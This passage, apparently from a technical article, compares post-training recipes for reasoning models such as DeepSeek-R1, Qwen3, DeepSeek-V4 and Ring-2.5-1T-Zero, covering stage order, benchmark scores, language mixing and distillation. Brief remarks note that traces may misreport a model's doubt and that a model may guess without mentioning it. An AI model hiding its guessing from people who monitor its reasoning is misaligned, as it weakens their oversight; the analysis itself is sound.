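The cold start accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain on IF-Eval. After this stage, however, the model scored lower than R1-Zero in mathematics and science, by 18.9 points on AIME, 30.1 on CNMO and 9.7 on GPQA. DeepSeek attributes these drops to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

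Dev1 and R1-Zero were both trained from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so Dev1's lower score doesn't reflect a loss of R1-Zero's abilities. R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, while Dev1 had seen only a few thousand examples. The base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems at the start of R1-Zero's training, so the cold start brought it most of the way to R1-Zero's level. Some of that rise may be due to the prompt, since Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek's template can make a base model perform far below its ability.

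Programming scores, however, were higher after the cold start. Dev1 beat R1-Zero by 14.5 points on medium problems and 6.1 on hard ones, before any reinforcement learning of its own. The contest problems in the cold-start data may have helped, or R1-Zero may often have found the right approach but presented its code badly. R1-Zero's score on Aider-Polyglot, a test of editing existing code, fits the second explanation. It scored 12.2%, while V3, which was weaker at reasoning but better trained to follow instructions, scored 49.6%.

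The first round of reinforcement learning recovered much of the difference in mathematics, with gains of 15 points on AIME and 15.9 on CNMO. The IF-Eval score barely changed, whereas R1-Zero's fell from its base model's 58.6 to 46.6 after reinforcement learning. A supervised stage may therefore protect a model's ability to follow instructions during later reasoning training. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two runs also differed in their rewards and probably in their length.

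Dev3 matched or beat Dev2 almost everywhere, although it had learned mainly by imitating Dev2's outputs. The selection of those outputs helps explain this, since Dev2 solved only 74% of AIME problems but every reasoning example used from it had a correct answer. The result is also relevant to the dispute over whether mixing languages helps models reason. DeepSeek removed mixed-language traces from the examples, and mathematics scores rose. If mixing were essential to Dev2's reasoning, imitating only its single-language traces should have lowered those scores. However, the benefit of so many correct examples could have hidden a small loss.

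The final stage changed reasoning scores by less than two points in mathematics and science, but raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.5 points. Part of that gain may have come from training on a reward similar to the test, since in both a language model compares two responses and picks the more helpful one. DeepSeek took its judging prompt from Arena-Hard, another benchmark on which R1 did well. Better evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place there with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model, in a ranking adjusted for length and formatting. DeepSeek gives no Chatbot Arena rankings for the intermediate versions, so we can't tell from people's votes how much each stage contributed.

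### Why R1 stayed behind R1-Zero on two tests

The final R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but 9.3 points lower on CNMO and 4.3 lower on GPQA. The AIME lead is too small to mean much, since it amounts to about half a problem out of 30. The GPQA gap is equal to eight or nine of the test's 198 questions, and DeepSeek averaged 64 samples per question, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain it.

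R1 scores lower than R1-Zero on GPQA, by 1.8 points in the first version of DeepSeek's report and 4.3 points in the later one. R1's score is 71.5% in both versions, but R1-Zero's is 73.3% in the first and 75.8% in the later one.

DeepSeek had worried that examples written in a human style would stop a model from finding better ways to reason, and the remaining gap on CNMO fits that concern. But R1 also had less reinforcement learning. All of its training took about 40% as much computation as R1-Zero's, and part of that went into supervised fine-tuning. CNMO scores rose after every stage from Dev1 onward, so none of the later stages visibly damaged the model's mathematics, and more training might have raised its scores further. Continuing the first round of reinforcement learning for as long as R1-Zero's would help to distinguish the two explanations.

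### What the benchmarks could not detect

None of these scores measures language mixing or the readability of a trace. The tests in mathematics, science and programming check only the result, so a correct result scores the same whether the trace is garbled or clear. For AlpacaEval, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final answer. R1-Zero scored low there partly because it wrote so little outside its trace, and much of Dev1's improvement may come from its habit of adding a written solution. IF-Eval comes closest to measuring one of the original defects, since it tests whether the response has the required form.

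DeepSeek tested each stage for abilities that the repairs might harm, but it published no stage-by-stage measurements of the defects themselves. Its claim that R1 is more readable than R1-Zero rests on its own reading of the outputs and on the design of the training data. Li and colleagues compared language switching in R1-Zero and R1, but not in the versions in between. They found that R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero but produced less foreign text.

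Each stage also changed several things at once. The cold start introduced clean language, a conversational style, written solutions and worked reasoning. The second supervised stage applied three readability filters, added new subjects and far more data, and restarted from the base model. If Dev3 wrote more clearly than Dev2, any of these changes could be the reason. Removing one filter at a time and counting the defects in the resulting models would show how much each filter contributed, but would require fine-tuning a very large model several times.

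### Defects that remained in R1

DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and warns that R1 may still mix languages when a question is in another language. It might reason and even answer in English. All the reinforcement learning questions and most of the supervised data were in Chinese or English, so the filters and rewards could do little to correct this.

R1 was also weaker than V3 at calling external functions, holding long conversations, playing complex roles and producing JSON, a strict data format. Most of its supervised examples contained a single question and answer, which DeepSeek thinks may have limited its conversational ability. Its IF-Eval score stayed below V3's 86.1. R1 thus recovered most, but not all, of what ordinary post-training gives a model.

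Some of R1-Zero's defects reappeared when R1 processed long inputs. Marjanović and colleagues hid one made-up fact in about 120,000 tokens of unrelated documents and asked R1 to find it. R1 succeeded in 95 of 100 tests but sometimes produced incoherent text. In one case, it broke off mid-sentence in English and continued with a Java programming tutorial in Chinese. It never closed its reasoning section or gave an answer.

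R1's own long traces could have the same effect. In another test, the researchers told R1 to state a historical fact, solve ten AIME problems and then repeat the fact. Some of the failures were gibberish. The researchers give no rate for either kind of breakdown. They also used R1 through Together, an outside host, so a server fault is possible, as it was with Jose's nonsensical traces.

Repetition persisted in a milder form. Marjanović and colleagues report that R1 returns to ideas it has already checked, which they call rumination. The share of repeated five-word sequences in its traces rose with the difficulty of the math problems, and on some programming tasks R1 seemed stuck in an endless loop. DeepSeek's filters had removed obvious repetition from the examples, but they would miss a trace in which the model repeatedly checked the same step in different words.

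R1's readable style can mislead readers. DeepSeek warns that the model's vivid, first-person reasoning mainly reflects its developers' choices and isn't a sign of human-like intelligence. Marjanović and colleagues also caution that human-looking patterns may come from the selection and rewriting of the training data. They quote R1's reasoning on a problem about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The trace begins, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", then reaches the correct total of three and checks it repeatedly. The opening remark may not be an honest report of doubt, because annotators and V3 had written the training examples in this conversational voice, and the researchers found that R1 kept re-examining conclusions about which it had just expressed confidence.

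## How other developers order the stages

Several later reasoning models follow an order much like DeepSeek-R1's. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 as sharing a basic structure, in which imitation establishes the form of the output and reinforcement learning then improves the model's judgement. The recipes differ in where the clean examples come from and in what happens to habits that a model picks up during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek now trains separate specialist models and combines them. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, instead gave a very large model no supervised examples until after its first round of reinforcement learning.

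The table compares six recipes. The DeepSeek-V4 recipe ends with on-policy distillation, in which the model in training writes its own responses and learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token.

| Model | Order of stages | Source of the supervised traces | Amount | Measures against mixing, repetition, bad format or excess length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | R1-Zero's outputs, rewritten; later its own | Thousands, then 800,000 examples | Language-consistency reward; filters for mixing and repetition |
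| Qwen3 (two largest models) | SFT, RL, SFT, RL | QwQ-32B's outputs; later its own | Not stated | Filters for mixing and repetition; format rewards in the last stage |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | RL on specialists, SFT on their outputs, RL | The specialists | Not stated | Language-consistency reward; length penalty |
| DeepSeek-V4 | SFT and RL on specialists, on-policy distillation | Not stated | Not stated | Length penalties |
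| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero | RL, SFT, RL, RL | Its own outputs after the first stage | Not stated | Format reward; selection of short traces |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RL only | None | None | Instruction following as a training task |

Two other recipes also use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. According to *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), the Chinese company Meituan gave its base model extra training on reasoning data, then a compact round of supervised fine-tuning, and then large-scale reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for text and images, describes supervised fine-tuning, then distillation from a stronger model, and finally reinforcement learning.

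### Qwen3's filtered examples

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four training stages for the two largest Qwen3 models (235 and 32 billion parameters). For the cold start, Alibaba's Qwen team collected questions with answers that a program could check. It discarded questions that an older model could answer without reasoning, so that the examples would not encourage guessing. QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining question.

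Li and colleagues counted cases of mixed languages in QwQ's output, and Jose found that some of its traces were illegible. The Qwen team used filters to remove responses with wrong answers, substantial repetition, obvious guesswork, inappropriate language mixing, sudden changes of style, or a final summary that disagreed with the trace. DeepSeek had gone further with R1 by rewriting the traces that passed its filters. Filtering should restrict later exploration less than rewriting does, because it leaves the reasoning as the model wrote it. However, a developer who only filters is limited to the responses that the model produces.

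The team kept this stage small, with few examples and few training steps, because it wanted to teach basic patterns of reasoning without limiting what the model could learn afterwards. A stronger form of the same concern led DeepSeek to leave supervised fine-tuning out of R1-Zero altogether.

Reinforcement learning then used only 3,995 questions. Over 170 steps, the larger model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1%. R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps, but the two counts are not directly comparable because the amount of data per step can vary widely. A shorter run would give unwanted habits fewer updates to spread. That might explain why the Qwen team's account of this stage mentions no reward for consistent language, but the report includes no measurements of language mixing before or after it.

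The second supervised stage, unlike DeepSeek's, was meant to produce one model that could answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the team mixed both kinds of example. The model from the previous stage generated the reasoning examples, and the team kept only selected outputs. The team then continued training that same model, whereas DeepSeek had gone back to the base model. An unwanted habit would therefore disappear only if the new examples trained it away. Some later Qwen models do not combine the two modes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, for example, has no switch between them.

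The last stage applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task. Rules scored instruction following and format, including the tags around the trace. For other tasks, an older Qwen model compared the response with a reference answer, or a reward model trained on people's preferences gave it a score.

The report gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. LengthCtrl, one of the team's own tests, measures how closely a piece of creative writing matches a requested length.

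| | After the first RL stage | After the second SFT stage | After the final RL stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| LengthCtrl | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

After the first round of reinforcement learning, the model gained 12 points in instruction following but lost 2.7 points on programming and 2.4 on AIME, or less than one problem out of 30. The Qwen team suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's ability to solve hard problems, and says it accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. Such losses can be avoided, since R1's mathematics and programming scores were higher after the corresponding stages than before them. But R1 scored only 74.0% on AIME when those stages began, so it had more room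 to improve.

These scores start after the first round of reinforcement learning, so they don't show what the cold start contributed. None of them measures readability either, so the only evidence on that is Jose's disputed grades.

### Specialist models as teachers

In R1's training, each stage could weaken abilities gained in an earlier one, as when a reward for helpfulness lowered programming scores. For V3.2, DeepSeek instead started from one base checkpoint and used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated the training data for a single general model. That model performed only slightly worse than the specialists in their areas, and further reinforcement learning closed the gap. DeepSeek ran this last stage on reasoning, tool use and human preferences together, so that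 improving one would not weaken another.

The final stage again included a language-consistency reward and a length penalty. DeepSeek also found that a change in sampling helped keep the language consistent. In top-p sampling, the program ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches a threshold, and picks only from those. If the English continuations of a sentence have a combined probability of 98% and one Chinese word has 0.5%, a threshold of 95% will almost certainly exclude the Chinese word, so training cannot reinforce it.

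With this method, the probability ratio in GRPO would otherwise compare a model that chose from a restricted set of probable tokens with one that could choose any token, so DeepSeek applied the same restriction to both. The method can stop rare slips from becoming common, but it does little about a Chinese word that the model already uses often, since that word would be among the probable tokens. DeepSeek reports observing the benefit but gives no figures for it.

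*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the specialists but changes how DeepSeek combines them. Each specialist goes through supervised fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards for its own area. In place of the final round of mixed reinforcement learning, DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation with more than ten specialists as teachers. If $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$, with weight $w_i$, training minimises

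$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}).$$

The student writes a response, and at every token the loss compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. DeepSeek intends the student to follow the relevant specialist for each task, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem.

Unlike a reward for correct answers, which credits a whole output at once, distillation corrects each token separately, whether or not the final answer is right. For example, suppose that at some point the student gives a Chinese word a probability of 5%, and the teacher gives it 0.1%. If all the other possibilities count as one, the divergence is

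$$0.05\,\log\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95\,\log\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.148.$$

Training lowers this figure by making the Chinese word less likely. In the reverse case, where the teacher gives the word a 5% probability and the student 0.1%, the divergence is only about 0.046. The loss is therefore about three times as large when the student uses a stray word that the teacher avoids as when it avoids one that the teacher uses.

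Many implementations calculate the loss only for the token the student wrote. In this example, the student would write the Chinese word in only one in 20 samples. Those samples would produce a strong correction, and the rest a very weak signal in the other direction. The average is the same as when the loss covers the whole vocabulary, but individual updates are erratic. DeepSeek uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so the correction occurs even when the student writes an English word. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests that information about the tokens the student did not write may matter more when many specialists teach one model than when only one does.

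None of this makes the student's text readable if the teacher's text is not. A mathematics specialist that started to mix languages during its own reinforcement learning would pass the language mixing on to the student, as R1 did to its distilled versions. DeepSeek could at least filter the texts R1 generated for training those versions. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities, so the developer has no teacher text to filter and has to correct each specialist beforehand.

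It is unclear how far DeepSeek did this for V4. In describing post-training, DeepSeek mentions length penalties, which it varied to produce different levels of reasoning effort, but no reward for consistent language. That reward may have carried over from V3.2, since the specialists' training adapts V3.2's. DeepSeek says that distillation avoids the drop in performance that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning, but it doesn't report a matched run that kept the older stage. The case for distillation as a remedy for unreadable reasoning is therefore based on how the loss works rather than on a measurement.

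### A trillion parameters and no examples at the start

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses an approach much closer to RL-only training. Its trillion-parameter model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, learned without human-written reasoning examples. The first stage applies reinforcement learning to a base model and copies much of R1-Zero's recipe, including its two rewards, but gives the KL penalty a tenth of the weight.

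This stage brought the model to 89.1% on AIME 2024, but it also produced very long traces with redundant steps and circular arguments. Responses became longer even for easy questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. In a smaller, 104-billion-parameter model, raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length and hardly improved the reward. Tang and colleagues also list poor readability, meaning a lack of clear structure, among the problems of simply scaling up RL-only training.

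Their remedy was a supervised stage that used the model's own outputs. They sampled several responses to each question and chose the shortest correct one. They then had the model identify passages in it that seemed redundant, and removed them. Finally, like DeepSeek with R1, they went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on the selected text. This removed small numerical differences between the sampling and training programs. These differences had built up as the traces grew longer, and could make training collapse.

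No person or other model rewrote the text, and the selection favoured brevity over clarity. Brevity can reduce clarity, since the shortest correct trace may skip steps. In tests by Roytburg and colleagues, concise traces helped weaker models less than long ones did.

Two more rounds of reinforcement learning followed. The table shows the scores after the first three stages. IMOAnswerBench is a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

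| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| First RL stage | 89.1 | 84.2 | 59.3 |
| SFT on its own shortened traces | 92.3 | 88.1 | 63.8 |
| Second RL stage | 93.5 | 92.5 | 72.7 |

The last stage trained the model to reason at three different lengths, depending on the prompt, and slightly lowered its best scores. Tang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to interference between the three modes.

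They divided each output's loss by its number of tokens to limit length in the second round. In their tests on the smaller model, responses grew without this division and stayed flat with it. Liu and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for wrong answers. The two results may be compatible, because the division has the reverse effect on correct answers. The net effect could then depend on how often the model is right. This is only a possible explanation, since the two groups used different algorithms.

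In one of their experiments, the researchers eliminated garbled text by changing a single format rule. The original rule required tags only around the reasoning, and the smaller model's outputs grew rapidly while the reward did not change. When the researchers read the outputs, they found endless garbled text after the answer. They then required tags around the answer too, and required the output to end directly after the closing tag, which stopped the growth. As in the SPAR experiments, nonsense had accumulated where it could not affect the answer. The result shows that a strict format rule can work on a base model, even though a similar rule made Llama-3.1-8B collapse in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. A model with 104 billion parameters could probably follow the format more easily from the start.

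The researchers needed an extra, hand-designed reward to make the 104-billion-parameter model structure its reasoning and check its work. The trillion-parameter model did both without one, and divided its traces into numbered steps under headings. Greater size may therefore fix some presentation problems. But the traces also contained mild swearing and phrases such as "brain fart", which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet forums in the pretraining data. In one example, the model wrote that a question was badly worded and that it would "wing it and go with 2". The Qwen team's filters would have removed such a response as guesswork. But an admission of guessing is useful to someone monitoring a model's reasoning, and a model that has learned only from examples without visible guesses may guess without mentioning it.

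Tang and colleagues also tested readability directly. They had a language model compare Ring's traces on 90 AIME problems with those of four other models, including GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Zhipu and Kimi K2.6 from Moonshot. Judging by coherence, clear expression and the absence of flaws, it chose Ring's in most comparisons with each of the four. On problems that all five models solved, Ring's traces averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the length of the others.

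The researchers conclude that people find these traces easier to follow, but a judge model rated the traces and no people took part. The judge may simply give higher ratings to numbered headings or short texts. The problems were all in mathematics, and the criteria did not include language mixing. The five models also differ in their pretraining and size, so the result cannot show that Ring's order of stages made its traces clearer. Ring was also less accurate than GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 on AIME 2026. It scored at most 93.2%, even with an extended context window, compared with 95.3% and 96.4%.

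### Exploration and the price of repair

The main argument for starting without examples is that a model might discover ways of reasoning that imitation would have kept it from finding. One test is to count the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. If reinforcement learning only made existing solutions more common, this number would not rise.

Tang and colleagues let their model try each problem 1,024 times. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on single attempts kept improving. *DeepSeekMath* had found no such rise, but its model was far smaller and had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The result supports the idea that reinforcement learning from a base model finds some new solutions, at least at first. A cold start replaces this early phase, so the concern about lost exploration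 is reasonable. A second run from the same base model, with a cold start, would be needed to show whether the model would have solved fewer problems or the same ones sooner.

A comparison by the Qwen team favours imitation. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the outputs of larger Qwen3 models and continued training it in two ways on mathematics and programming questions.

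| | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

The team concludes that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve. The evidence for this is thin, because the rise from 90.0% to 93.3% is one problem out of 30, and the gain on AIME 2025 was also one problem. But there is no sign that learning from a teacher narrowed the model's abilities, and it used about a tenth as much compute as reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues report a similar advantage. Their 104-billion-parameter model reached 71.2% on AIME 2024 through its own reinforcement learning and 86.2% after fine-tuning on traces from the trillion-parameter model.

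Both comparisons depend on a better teacher, which someone must train first. A developer with a strong model can use it to give smaller models clean, accurate reasoning at little cost, so RL-only training offers those models little benefit. The strongest model may have no such teacher, and Tang and colleagues see exploration as valuable in that case. Their model still needed a supervised stage to shorten its traces. That stage did not lower its scores, but the examples came from the model itself, so the result is little evidence about the effect of examples that people or other models have written or revised.

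### Effects that the reports isolate

The Qwen team's comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning is the clearest test of a single stage because both runs began from the same model, though it measured only accuracy. Qwen3's scores after each later stage show what changed, but each stage combined several changes in data and rewards, so the cause of any gain remains uncertain. Tang and colleagues isolated parts of a stage by changing the format rule, the KL penalty and the loss calculation one at a time. Their format test identified a cause of garbled text. Without the KL penalty, the gap between the sampling and training programs kept growing until the reward crashed, so even a very weak penalty can matter for stability.

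None of these experiments removes a supervised stage and then measures language mixing or legibility. The RL-only models in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, suit such a test well. The developers applied reinforcement learning to their base model in five separate settings: mathematics, programming, precise instruction following, general chat and a mixture of all four. They published the training questions and the code, and removed questions that overlapped with the pretraining data.

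R1-Zero's training included neither chat nor instruction following, so its bare answers could have come from the choice of tasks or from the missing supervised stage. Comparing Olmo's mathematics model with its mixed-task model would help separate these explanations. Training the same base model again, with a small cold start before the same reinforcement learning, would show what the supervised stage adds.
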